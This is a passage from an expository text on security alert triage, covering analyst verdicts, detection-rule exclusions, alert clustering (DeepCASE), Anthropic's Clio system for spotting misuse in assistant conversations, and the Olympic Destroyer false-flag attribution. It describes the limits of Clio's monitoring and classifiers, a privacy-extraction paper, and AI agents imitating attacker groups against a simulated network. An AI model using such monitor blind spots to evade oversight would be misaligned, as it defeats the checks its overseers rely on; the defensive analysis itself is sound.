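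An analyst who gave the right verdict for the wrong reason could have been lucky, since there were only two possible answers and four of the six cases were false. Someone who called every case false would have scored 67%. The analysts as a group did better than that, and luck would not explain how well they told true alerts from false ones. They answered "true" in 19 of 24 verdicts on true alerts, and in only 5 of 48 verdicts on false ones.

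That could be tacit skill, where analysts recognised the cases correctly but could not explain how. Moosmann and colleagues accept that some participants may have known the cause and expressed it badly, and five minutes per case left little time to write a clear explanation. But in both of the true cases, a security tool had already blocked something and labelled it malicious, and some analysts gave that label as their whole explanation. They may have been following the tool, which would be sensible if its labels are usually right but would not show skill in judging alerts.

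The analysts in this study never faced a case where the right and wrong reasons for closing an alert would lead to different verdicts. A better test would include one, such as the same download from a machine outside the developers' group. An analyst with tacit skill should notice that something is off, even without being able to say what, while an analyst who has merely got used to the alert would close it again.

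Kersten and colleagues offer some evidence that analysts can do better than recognition alone. They had ten first-tier analysts judge alerts from a real network, and those who followed a four-stage process for gathering evidence were 2.5 times more likely to reach an accurate verdict.

Moosmann and colleagues found no sign that more experienced or more confident participants gave better explanations. A participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest, while one who rated their own ability as low gave several good ones. Another expressed high confidence, finished in 18 minutes and did not look at the details of the alerts. But the range of relevant experience was narrow. Nobody had been a security analyst for more than three years, and four had done the job for less than six months. Few of them could therefore have had the long practice with good feedback that sound intuition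 needs. With 12 participants, the study could also easily have missed a real connection.

The six cases were hand-picked, and two of the people who chose them also judged the explanations. The researchers scored the Windows connection check as a false alert, but in a footnote they say that the machine involved should never have produced that traffic and call the alert true. If the footnote is right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 83% to 75%. The study shows that the gap between verdicts and reasons can be large at a working centre, but its percentages should not be applied to analysts in general.

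### When a familiar alert becomes a filter

An analyst who is tired of closing the same harmless alert can ask for an exclusion, a clause that stops the rule from firing in certain circumstances. The reason the alert is harmless then matters more than the verdict, because it determines what to exclude. An exclusion for developers' machines using the developers' firewall rule would remove a small, well-understood group of alerts, while one for Ubuntu downloads would hide those downloads for everyone.

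*The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied what happens to exclusions after people add them to detection rules. Companies rarely publish their rules, so the study used SigmaHQ, a public collection that security staff from many organisations contribute to and many others copy from. It examined 8,234 changes to the logic of these rules over nine years. Maintainers narrowed a rule by adding exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew exclusions 304 times, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 86% ended up narrower than they began.

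The researchers estimate that 87% of exclusions are still in force after three years. When maintainers remove one, they usually do so within the first year. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran suggest, though they did not test this, that exclusions last because people review a rule when it fires, and an exclusion prevents the alerts that would have made someone reconsider it. An analyst who keeps closing a familiar alert can still notice if it looks different.

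One rule in the collection fires when a program loads a Windows component used for managing backup copies. Backup software does this routinely, but ransomware also does it just before encrypting a victim's files. Maintainers have added 27 exclusions to the rule, of which 24 are unchanged and three were only respelled. In October 2022 they excluded everything in the folders where Windows normally installs programs. In a comment, they ask users to replace this exclusion with the specific backup programs they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later, so anyone who copies the rule without reading the comment also copies the exclusion.

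Attackers can read these rules as well. Of the exclusions that name a file or folder, 64% would also cover a malicious program given a suitable name, without needing administrator rights. Maintainers kept exclusions just as long even when the rule provided the only protection against some technique, but there were only 71 such exclusions, so the comparison is weak.

One researcher checked the counting method by hand and found it correct for 83% of the additions that he could judge. The larger uncertainty is whether the exclusions did any harm, which the study could not determine because it had no data from the networks where people use the rules. Many exclusions are surely worth having, given how many alerts an analyst would otherwise face. But everyone who uses a rule then relies on somebody's earlier judgment that the excluded activity was harmless, even if they have never seen that activity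 themselves.

### The alert at Target

At Target, an American retail chain, a true alert reached people who could have acted on it. In 2013 attackers broke into the company's network and installed software to steal customers' card details. A few months earlier Target had bought a detection system for $1.6 million. According to Alahmadi and her co-authors, the system detected the malicious software, and analysts at Target's security operations centre in Bangalore passed the alert to the centre in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it.

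The system could also have deleted the software automatically, but Target's security staff had turned that function off, so stopping the attack depended on somebody in Minneapolis believing the alert. Many centres likewise don't let detection tools act on their own, because a false alarm could then interrupt the business.

Alahmadi and her co-authors suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of it. That would fit the cry-wolf effect, but it is a guess. Judging whether this was undertrust would require knowing how many similar alerts the new system had raised and how many had been true. Colleagues in Bangalore had also examined the alert and thought it worth passing on to the Minneapolis team. How much weight their judgement deserved depends on how selective they were. Some analysts at outside security firms told Alahmadi's team that they pass on nearly anything suspicious for fear of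 missing something, and an escalation from a centre that worked like that would add little to the original alert.

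## Software that groups alerts into clusters: DeepCASE and Clio

An analyst who closes the same harmless alert every Sunday is repeating one judgement. Software can reduce this repetition by grouping similar alerts into clusters, so that the analyst judges a few alerts in each cluster and applies the verdict to the rest. Checking ten alerts in a cluster of 1,000 saves 99% of the work, provided the same verdict is correct for the other 990. The analyst can't confirm that without checking them, which would use up the time saved.

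DeepCASE, a research prototype, groups security alerts into clusters. Clio, a tool built by the AI company Anthropic, groups people's conversations with an AI assistant and also names each cluster.

### From one alert to a labelled cluster

Many alerts are ambiguous on their own. A program that contacts the same outside server at regular intervals (known to security staff as beaconing) may be malware waiting for instructions or an ordinary application checking for updates. Earlier alerts from the same machine can help show which it is, so *DEEPCASE* (van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, 2022) groups alerts by what came before them.

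For each new alert, DeepCASE collects up to ten earlier alerts from the same machine, going back no more than a day. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, then gives each earlier alert a weight. The researchers trained the network to predict the new alert's type from the earlier alerts, so it learned to give more weight to those that help with the prediction. DeepCASE keeps only the weights, which add up to 1, because the new alert has already arrived and its type doesn't need to be predicted.

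When the network gives the alert that arrived a probability below 20%, DeepCASE looks for the weights that would have made that alert most likely. In the researchers' test, this raised the share of alerts that reached 20% from 86% to 92%. An analyst has to handle the alerts that still fall below 20% without help.

In one example from the paper, a machine set off three beaconing alerts, four alerts for logging in to a cryptocurrency mining service and three others. The network put 97% of the weight on the beaconing alerts, so the sequence of alerts joined a beaconing cluster. Without the learned weights, it would have joined a broader cluster that mixed beaconing with cryptocurrency mining.

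To compare two sequences, DeepCASE adds up the weights for each type of alert in each sequence, and then adds up the differences:

distance = sum, over all alert types, of |weight in sequence 1 − weight in sequence 2|

Suppose one sequence has 97% of its weight on beaconing and 3% on mining, and another has 93% and 7%. The distance between them is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. DeepCASE treats sequences as neighbours if they are at most 0.1 apart, so these two are neighbours. It forms clusters of at least five sequences. A cluster can grow as a chain in which each sequence is close to the next, so the sequences at either end may be much more than 0.1 apart. Alerts that fit no cluster go to an analyst.

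The analyst investigates a sample from each cluster, for instance ten sequences, like ordinary alerts. If all ten get the same verdict, it becomes the label for the whole cluster. If they don't, the analyst can go through the entire cluster or, to be cautious, label it with the highest risk found. DeepCASE stores the label and applies it to every later sequence that matches the cluster. If the label is "harmless", the software discards the matching alerts without anyone looking at them.

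### What DeepCASE saved and what it got wrong

The main test of DeepCASE used 10.5 million alerts from 20 organisations over five months, with about two thirds of the alerts coming from one organisation. The data came from Lastline, a security company that employed three of the researchers. Security staff had confirmed 45,100 of the alerts as parts of attacks. The others had risk levels from "high" down to "info", a level for notices unrelated to any security risk.

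In the first month, DeepCASE sorted 94% of 2 million alerts into 1,642 clusters. An analyst then had to check ten samples from each cluster and the 111,000 alerts that fitted no cluster. That left about 127,000 alerts to check, 94% fewer than the original 2 million, and most of them were alerts that DeepCASE could not group. In the later months, it labelled 87% of alerts automatically, and the total reduction in workload was 91%. That figure counts every automatically labelled alert as work saved, though somebody would still have to respond to the ones labelled as attacks.

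Simpler methods did less well than DeepCASE. Showing repeated alerts only once a day saved 88% of the work but rated 1.3% of alerts too low. Handwritten rules for combining alerts were over 99% accurate but covered at most 37% of alerts. Clustering without the learned weights left about twice as much work as DeepCASE in the later months, although it did slightly better in the first month.

Van Ede and colleagues report that DeepCASE rated 47 of 6.1 million automatically labelled alerts too low, or less than 0.001%. However, 89% of the 6.1 million belonged at the lowest level, so they could not be rated too low. Of the roughly 35,000 alerts at medium risk or above, DeepCASE rated 44 too low, or about one in 800. It labelled none of the 12,878 attack alerts below "high". But one alert that it labelled as harmless was the first sign of Bladabindi, a program that gives an intruder access to a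 computer. No alerts had come before it, so DeepCASE had no context to compare.

It rated alerts too high far more often. The shares below follow from the paper's counts of true and assigned risk levels.

| Label from DeepCASE | Alerts | Share of labels that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Info | 4,896,718 | over 99.99% |
| Low | 944,855 | 70% |
| Medium | 93,346 | 3% |
| High | 150,615 | 2% |
| Attack | 13,847 | 93% |

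Only about one in 44 of the alerts labelled "high" was that serious. This is probably because the labelling rule is cautious, so one high-risk sequence in a sample can raise the label of thousands of harmless alerts. That is a reasonable trade-off if the labels are mainly used to decide which alerts to discard, but it makes them a poor basis for deciding which to investigate first.

No analyst took part in the test. The researchers simulated the labelling with the risk levels already stored in the data, so every sampled alert got the recorded verdict. At a working centre, analysts would sometimes be wrong, as they were in 17% of the verdicts that Moosmann's team collected. A wrong label on a DeepCASE cluster would have affected more than 1,100 alerts on average, instead of just one.

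### Ten clean samples

Even an analyst who never makes a mistake can mislabel a cluster because of what the sample happens to contain. Suppose that 5 of a cluster's 1,000 members are attacks and the analyst draws ten at random. The first draw has a 995 in 1,000 chance of being harmless, the second 994 in 999, and so on:

(995 ÷ 1,000) × (994 ÷ 999) × … × (986 ÷ 991) ≈ 0.95

About 95% of the time, the sample of ten contains no attack and the analyst labels the cluster harmless. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the five attacks, the analyst would need to check 450 members, nearly half the cluster. Ten clean results are good evidence against a cluster that is mostly attacks but weak evidence against one with a few, because even a cluster that is one-quarter attacks would produce ten clean results about one time in 20.

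In the Lastline data, 238 of the 1,642 clusters contained more than one risk level, and these held a third of all clustered alerts. The largest had 280,100 alerts. Most of the mixing was between neighbouring levels, such as low and medium, which is less worrying than attacks mixed with harmless notices.

Van Ede and colleagues calculate that ten samples are enough to label a mixed cluster correctly about 85% of the time. Across all clusters the figure is 98%, because most are not mixed. Both averages weight every cluster equally, so a cluster of 20 that is half attacks counts as much as one of 200,000 with a handful of attacks. They are therefore a poor guide to large clusters with few attacks, where a wrong label would hide the most.

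The label also applies to future alerts. If 10,000 more sequences match the cluster over the next year and the share of attacks stays the same, DeepCASE will discard another 50 attacks. Like an exclusion in a detection rule, the label removes the alerts that might have made someone reconsider it. Drawing a fresh sample every month would help, although each sample of the same size would have the same chance of missing the attacks.

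### What counts as similar

The features that the software compares determine which alerts it groups together. DeepCASE compares alert types but ignores how important a machine is. Some alerts therefore got too low a rating because analysts had earlier seen similar sequences on machines less important to the business. DeepCASE also analyzes each machine separately, so it would not connect an intruder's first step on a laptop with the next one on a server. Nor would it connect steps taken two days apart, because it uses a one-day window.

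The cut-off for similarity is also a choice. Van Ede and colleagues chose 0.1 because it worked well on the first 1% of their data. In *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), a separate group, Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues, adjusted DeepCASE for an educational institution's network and got the best results with a cut-off of 0.8. Two neighbouring sequences could differ in where 5% of their weight fell with a cut-off of 0.1, and in where 40% fell with a cut-off of 0.8. Both settings may suit their own networks, but an analyst who moved from the first to the second would need to know that "similar" now had a much looser meaning.

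The software groups activity that leaves similar traces, even if the causes differ. The analyst sees each cluster as one item with one label, which makes it easy to assume a single cause. Update checks on 995 laptops and malware on five others could produce the same sequence of alerts and be placed in one cluster. The software could also split one intruder's activity across several clusters. Investigators face a similar problem when they use clusters of attacks to identify an attacker.

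The weights can also suggest a connection where none exists. Because they have to add up to 1, some earlier alerts always seem relevant, even if none is related to the new one. Teuwen and colleagues asked an expert from the security operations centre to weight by hand the alerts that preceded attack alerts. About half of DeepCASE's sets of weights were close to the expert's, and on the unfiltered data about 30% were very different. But a second expert agreed with the first only about as much as DeepCASE did, so the comparison cannot show whose weights were right. The experts had the most difficulty with sequences in which no earlier alert mattered.

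An attacker who knew how DeepCASE separates clusters could try to get an attack grouped with harmless activity by setting off harmless alerts first. Van Ede and colleagues estimate that this could work for about 6% of clusters, where the same final alert also appears in a harmless cluster. They also replaced some or all of the ten earlier alerts with random ones. DeepCASE passed 20% of sequences to an analyst when they replaced none, 36% when they replaced five and 98% when they replaced all ten. It still rated at least 96% of the remaining sequences correctly.

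### DeepCASE on a noisier network

Teuwen and colleagues mainly wanted to know how DeepCASE performs when attacks are extremely rare. They had 24.5 million alerts from about five weeks in 2022, but no successful attack took place in that time, so they replayed recordings of ten successful attacks, which produced 616 alerts. They also copied some of these alerts into the training data so that DeepCASE had attacks to learn from. This inflates its measured performance, but at every noise level they compared.

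The centre had not yet switched off its noisiest rules. On this unfiltered data, DeepCASE left 99% of the attack alerts unclassified for an analyst to review, along with about 104,000 harmless ones. About one in 170 of these alerts belonged to an attack, compared with one in 31,500 before sorting. Nearly all of this improvement came from recognising repetitive harmless activity. DeepCASE correctly labelled only two of the attack alerts and wrongly labelled three as harmless.

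The researchers then switched off noisy rules, as security centres usually do. The strictest version of this filtering removed 99.6% of the irrelevant alerts before DeepCASE grouped any, and in this data it removed none of the attack alerts. DeepCASE then correctly labelled 72% of the attack alerts and left the rest for an analyst, labelling none of them harmless. A centre considering this kind of software would probably benefit from switching off its noisy rules first.

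### Clio and its machine-written names

DeepCASE starts with alerts that a detector has already raised. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for patterns that nobody has written a rule for. There are far too many conversations for people to read, and reading them would intrude on users' privacy.

Clio uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chat assistants, to answer the same question about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done. The model has instructions to leave out private details. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard method called k-means then divides the conversations into groups around central points. Unlike the method in DeepCASE, k-means puts every conversation in the nearest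 group, even if it fits badly.

A language model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short summary. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories and displays them on a map that analysts can explore. For general research, it drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any group whose summary contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

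To test Clio, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the stages work together. But artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, and Clio can put a conversation in the right broad category even if the smaller group it belongs to has a misleading title.

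Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can make errors at each stage. The model may invent details or miss sarcasm when it summarises a conversation. It may group rare topics badly. A group's title may be too broad, fail to describe every member or overemphasise one theme. They treat the groups as leads to investigate and say that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Clio is also unsuitable for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

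Clio is more useful against misuse that is visible only across many conversations. In one case it found a large group of conversations in which many accounts were used to request search keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them. In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude.

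For this work, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the privacy check on summaries, and a few authorised staff can trace a cluster back to its accounts. They read conversations before acting, and Anthropic does not ban accounts automatically based on a cluster alone. These precautions are sensible because an innocent user can resemble a spammer closely enough to end up in the same cluster. The three published cases are all successes, so they don't show how often a suspicious cluster turns out to be innocent.

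Clio also helped Anthropic find recurring mistakes in its safety classifiers, the programs that flag harmful conversations. A language model scored conversations for how concerning they were, and the researchers looked for groups where the scores and the flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics from the fantasy game Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with job applications. A group of similar false alarms points to a fault in the classifier, even if each one might look like an accident on its own. But the researchers treated the model's scores as correct, so this comparison would not reveal a mistake that the model and the classifiers shared.

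### Why a name is already an interpretation

Analysts using DeepCASE read some members of a cluster before labelling it, while those using Clio see a label first. Before they see it, someone has chosen the question to ask about each conversation, a model has selected what to keep from the conversation, k-means has grouped the results, and a model has written a label based on a sample from the cluster. A different choice at any of these steps could have produced a different label.

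The paper describes a hypothetical analyst who flags a group called "Formulaic content generation for SEO" as a possible violation. SEO (search engine optimisation) means writing pages so that they rank higher in search results, which many honest businesses do. "Formulaic" is a judgement about the writing, and it makes the group sound like spam. A title such as "Write product descriptions for web shops" could fit many of the same conversations, and an analyst might scroll past it.

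A cluster's title can also suggest what users intended, although Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio cannot determine this for certain. Safety staff can check the title against the conversations, but people using Clio for general research normally can't, because its privacy design hides the conversations from them. They are much like an analyst who can't see the rule behind an alert, except that a fluent title makes it harder to notice that anything is missing.

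Language models have improved since 2024, and newer ones may write more accurate titles, but any title for a thousand conversations must leave out most of what they contain. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from Clio's output, describes Clio's final check, in which a model grades each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy. A summary can earn a 5 by containing only general details, even if they are inaccurate.

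### Grouping methods in 2026, and who tests them

*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) surveys 87 main studies, 30 of them on combining alerts into incidents. Many recent methods build a graph of programs, files, users and machines, and link two of them when, for example, one program started another. Such a link records something that happened, so it is better evidence that alerts share a cause than their resemblance is. However, these methods need detailed logs from each machine, and the number of possible links quickly becomes unmanageable.

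Alert-grouping systems have also had little testing in real security centres. The survey lists eleven representative systems for combining alerts and classes all their evidence as public test data or simulated attacks. Only a minority of the papers on graph methods report running costs or time saved for analysts. The survey puts DeepCASE in its top tier, for methods validated with analysts, which seems generous because the researchers simulated the labelling. Another 20 studies use language models for tasks such as summarising incidents, so machine-written descriptions are reaching security analysts too.

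Recruiting those analysts for experiments is difficult. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that suggests which information to look at when judging an alert. Because of this difficulty, the researchers trained it on simulated analysts, then tested it on 13 people who did not work in security. With one-off suggestions, these participants classified alerts 21% more accurately and 24% faster. Experienced analysts may gain less, since they often already know where to look, and they might also notice a bad suggestion sooner.

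## Naming the attacker from shared features: Olympic Destroyer

Threat analysts also rely on clusters. They compare each new intrusion with earlier ones, group similar ones and name each group, such as Lazarus or APT10. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled attacker who stays hidden in a network for a long time.) At this point the name only means that some intrusions look alike. Analysts still have to find out whether the same people were behind all of them, and whether those people work for a government.

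### From similar intrusions to a government

Talos, Cisco's threat research team, says analysts compare the attacker's methods, the choice of victims, the servers used, the traces left behind and the malware itself. If two intrusions involved the same unusual password-stealing program, an analyst might group them together, but that would be wrong if two teams had downloaded the program from the same website. Even if the intrusions do belong together, different people may have carried them out, since a team can sell its tools. Identifying those people doesn't reveal who pays them. To find that out, investigators usually need evidence from outside the malware, such as payment records or intercepted messages.

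Security companies also use different names for the same attackers, because each company forms its groups from the attacks it has seen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* lists four labels that researchers had used for one set of attackers: Sandworm Team, Telebots, Voodoo Bear and Iron Viking. The department identifies those attackers as Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The labels refer to a pattern of activity rather than to the unit's officers, who worked in a building in Khimki, near Moscow.

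### The attack on the opening ceremony

On 9 February 2018, during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, attackers released malware that researchers later named Olympic Destroyer. It copied passwords from each computer it reached and used them to spread to others. It also deleted files and stopped computers from restarting properly. The attack reportedly took the Olympic website offline, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters at the ceremony lost their wireless connection. Staff restored the systems within about 12 hours, according to Talos.

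Within about a week, researchers had published similarities between Olympic Destroyer and the malware of several known groups. Intezer, which specialises in recognising reused code, told SecurityWeek that it had found many small fragments "uniquely linked" to APT3, APT10 and APT12, three groups associated with China. The security company Recorded Future reported small but consistent similarities to malware from Lazarus, a group associated with North Korea, in *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed*.

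Talos reviewed the main clues later that month:

| Feature of Olympic Destroyer | Similar to malware from | Other possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 18.5% of its code matches a password-stealing tool | APT3 | The tool is based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| A function that creates encryption keys | APT10 | None given; Intezer knew of no other group that used it |
| It wipes only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Lazarus | Researchers had published a description of the method |
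| It looks for a file called "evtchk.txt" | Lazarus | Researchers had published similar file names |
| It steals passwords and spreads in similar ways | NotPetya, malware that struck companies worldwide in 2017 | Mimikatz again, and standard Windows tools |

### A forged list of tools

The Russian security company Kaspersky found what looked like a much better clue in the malware's Rich header. Microsoft's linker, which joins the parts of a Windows program into one file, usually adds this short record of the tools used, their versions and how many parts each produced. Microsoft has never documented the header, and most programmers have no reason to look at it. Two files with the same record therefore probably come from the same project or the same programmer's computer.

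The wiper in Olympic Destroyer, which deletes files, had a header identical to one in known Lazarus malware. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky as saying the header matched no other file the company knew of, harmless or malicious.

Kaspersky's researchers then compared the header with the rest of the file, as they describe on Securelist, the company's blog. According to the header, the programmer had used Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from 1998. But the file referred to a Windows component that did not exist in 1998, and its start-up code came from Visual Studio 2010. When the researchers built an almost identical program with the 2010 version, the linker produced a completely different header. They concluded that somebody had deliberately copied the header from a Lazarus file.

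They also found another version of the wiper, which someone in France had uploaded to a malware-scanning service on the day of the attack. Its header appeared genuine, and it lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutting a computer down. Kaspersky suggests that the attackers built it in a hurry after the attack and forgot to forge the header. But it may not have been built after the attack. Its timestamp is 10.42 GMT, and US prosecutors later put the main release of the wiper at about the same time, 7.42 p.m. in Korea. Attackers can also fake timestamps. The case for forgery doesn't depend on this second file, though, because the first is internally inconsistent.

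### The premise that failed

The argument for blaming Lazarus went like this:

1. The wiper and Lazarus malware share a feature.
2. Only Lazarus has that feature.
3. So Lazarus made the wiper.

The first premise was true, since the headers were identical, but the forgery showed that the second was false. Kaspersky's search had found this header only in Lazarus files. The conclusion follows only if nobody else could produce the header, and anyone with a copy of the Lazarus file could. If "feature" instead means the tools that built the file, the second premise might well be true, but the first is false because the wiper was built with different tools. The argument seems sound only if "feature" means the header in the first premise and the tools in the second.

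The APT3 link failed without any forgery. Many people use Mimikatz, so shared Mimikatz code is weak evidence of who wrote a program.

A likelihood ratio shows how much weight a feature loses once others can copy it. It compares how often the feature would appear if group A were responsible with how often it would appear if someone else were:

likelihood ratio = chance of the feature if group A did it ÷ chance of the feature if someone else did

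After seeing the feature, an analyst updates the odds by multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the analyst starts with a 20% chance that group A is responsible, or odds of 1 to 4. Half of group A's malware has a certain header, and another attacker's malware has it by accident once in 10,000 times. The ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.0001 = 5,000, so the odds become 1,250 to 1. The table shows how the result changes if some other attackers would copy the header on purpose.

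| Other attackers who would copy the header | Likelihood ratio | Chance that group A did it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 1% | about 50 | 93% |
| 5% | about 10 | 71% |
| 50% | about 1 | 20% |

A rarer header would hardly help, because searching millions of files for another match can rule out coincidence but not copying. Even if accidental matches happened only one time in a million, the chance in the 5% row would still be 71%.

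Evidence that the header is forged can even count in group A's favour. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that group A would put a false copy of its own header in a file, and a 5% chance that another attacker would forge group A's header. The ratio is then 0.02, and the chance that group A was responsible falls from 20% to 0.5%. But group A could also forge its own header to make it look as if someone had framed it. The more likely an analyst thinks this is, the less the forgery lowers the chance that group A was responsible.

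Adding more clues of the same kind may not help either. An analyst can multiply the ratios for the header, the wiping method and the file name only if these clues are independent, and they are not if a single decision to imitate Lazarus produced all three.

### Why experienced analysts held back

Many of the specialists who examined the malware doubted that the shared features identified the attacker. Talos and Recorded Future published their doubts in February 2018, before Kaspersky announced the forgery in March. Talos argued mainly that attackers could have copied the features from public code and research reports. Recorded Future objected that the overlaps were small and implicated groups with no obvious reason to work together. It argued that an analyst who sets a low enough standard for similarity can tell a coherent story about North Korea, China or Russia. It suggested that the mixture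 might itself be a sign of a false flag, an operation disguised as someone else's.

Kaspersky's researchers write on Securelist that they found the matching header on 13 February but did not publish it because it seemed too good to be true, given that the attackers had otherwise made almost no mistakes. But Kaspersky's *Olympic Destroyer*, an account for general readers, says the company's experts, like many others, suspected Lazarus at first. Perhaps people at the company disagreed, or remembered their doubts as stronger after they turned out to be right. Either way, Kaspersky checked the header against the file before it accused anyone.

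These doubts prevented a false accusation but did not identify the attacker. Talos's list of weak clues included the similarity to NotPetya, and US prosecutors later charged the same GRU unit with both attacks. The clue was still weak in February, since others could have copied those methods too. In March, Kaspersky called the question open, but noted that the attackers had used a hosting company and a privacy service it had seen Sofacy use before. Any paying customer could use both services. Sofacy is another name for APT28, which researchers generally identify as a different GRU unit, 26165. If that is right, this clue pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit.

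### What the indictment added

In October 2020, the US Department of Justice charged six GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer, NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) sets out several kinds of evidence that the malware alone could not provide:

- Links between operations: one officer created email accounts for deceiving a timekeeping company at the Games, using infrastructure that also served the malware attack.
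- Named people: Petr Pliskin and Yuriy Andrienko allegedly developed parts of the malware. Prosecutors link Pliskin's programming in January 2018 to the feature that stopped computers from restarting.
- Dated preparation: the attackers entered the network of a company supplying computer services to the Games by 21 December 2017, and collected passwords from more than 16,000 of its computers and servers a month later.
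- Behaviour afterwards: shortly after releasing the malware, they logged into a server in Moscow to look for news of the attack.
- Imitation: in the preceding months, they studied Lazarus malware in order to mimic it.

On 5 December 2017 the International Olympic Committee barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag because of a state doping programme. Prosecutors describe the attack as a response to the ban, but according to their indictment the officers began preparing deceptive emails about the Games in early November. The doping inquiry was already under way by then, so the officers may have expected the ban.

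Planting months of matching activity across servers, email accounts and victims' networks would be much harder than copying fewer than 100 bytes into a file. But the indictment mostly states what the officers did without explaining how investigators know, so a reader who accepts its account is trusting investigators whose evidence is partly hidden. The Department of Justice notes that the charges are accusations and that the defendants are presumed innocent.

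Assistant Attorney General Demers said that security researchers had also come to attribute the attack to Sandworm Team. The British government accused the GRU of posing as both North Korean and Chinese hackers, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, an entry in a cyber-law reference. Some of the Chinese links may therefore have been deliberate. But the indictment names only Lazarus as a group that the officers imitated, and Mimikatz alone could explain the overlap with APT3.

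### Automated attribution since 2025

Developers usually train attribution software on malware from a fixed list of groups. The software has to assign every new sample to one of those groups, so it always misattributes malware from any other group. *High-Precision APT Malware Attribution with Out-of-Scope Resilience* (Williams, Sobey and Karafili, 2026) describes a system that can leave a sample unattributed. In the paper's hardest test, 87% of the samples came from 60 groups absent from the training data, and the system left 94% of those samples unattributed.

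This is a large improvement, but many of the system's answers were still wrong because most samples came from unfamiliar groups. Of every 1,000 samples in that test, 870 came from such groups, and the system wrongly named a familiar group for about 52 of them. Even if it correctly named all 130 samples from familiar groups, only about 71% of its answers would be right. The reported precision of 92% therefore cannot be the share of all its answers that were correct. Declining to answer is also less likely to help against a good forgery, which is meant to resemble a familiar group.

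The training data also contain mistakes. *APT-ClaritySet* (2025), a large collection of malware labelled by group, has an estimated label accuracy of 96.43%, so about one label in 28 is wrong. Software trained on such labels can repeat the errors of the analysts who assigned them.

Language models can also treat a shared feature as proof of a shared author when they read threat reports. *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) describes how a model may merge two groups because a report mentions them together or because the same internet domain appears in attacks by both.

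More background information can improve a model's attribution. Adamov and Carlsson (2025), in *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate*, used conventional classifiers and ChatGPT to examine a 2022 attack on the Ukrainian government. They found overlaps with Sandworm but stronger evidence for Ember Bear, which they identify as another GRU unit. The evidence for Ember Bear was especially strong when they gave ChatGPT further training or extra intelligence. They conclude that such models can solve the attribution problem, which is too much to infer from one case. They had also established who the attacker was from other reports before they began, so the test does not show how well a model would do in the first week of an investigation.

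Attackers can copy habits as well as code. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the published profiles of five attacker groups and had them attack a simulated company network. Between 55% and 80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. However, all five imitations began the same way and many of their later actions were alike, so some of the match may reflect techniques that most attackers use.

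## False alarms and misses: laboratory experiments and air traffic controllers

When attribution software leaves a group unnamed, there are fewer false accusations, but more culprits go unidentified. Every detector has a similar trade-off between false alarms and misses. In laboratory studies of how both kinds of error affect people's behaviour, psychologists have repeatedly found that false alarms make people slower or less willing to respond, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. But researchers who looked for this effect among working air traffic controllers did not find it.

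### Thirty-two false alarms or thirty-two misses

If compliance and reliance are separate, as Meyer's experiment with students sorting items suggested, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and misses only reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students at the University of Illinois. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. There were 80 half-minute trials, each with a different safe range for the gauge, and the student had to press a key if the reading left that range. Half the trials contained such a fault. One group had no help. The other three had a synthetic voice that announced faults, and they knew whether it was perfect or which kind of mistake it made.

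| Aid | True alerts | False alarms | Misses | Average time to report a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s |

Both faulty aids were right in 60% of trials. After a true alert, students whose aid was prone to misses reacted in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as those with a perfect aid, so the misses had not reduced their compliance. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds that students with no aid took to notice the same faults.

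The slow group had probably learned to check the gauge before answering, which delayed their response to true alerts. "Cry wolf" describes that delay, but not the fact that they still reported a fault after 35% of the false alarms.

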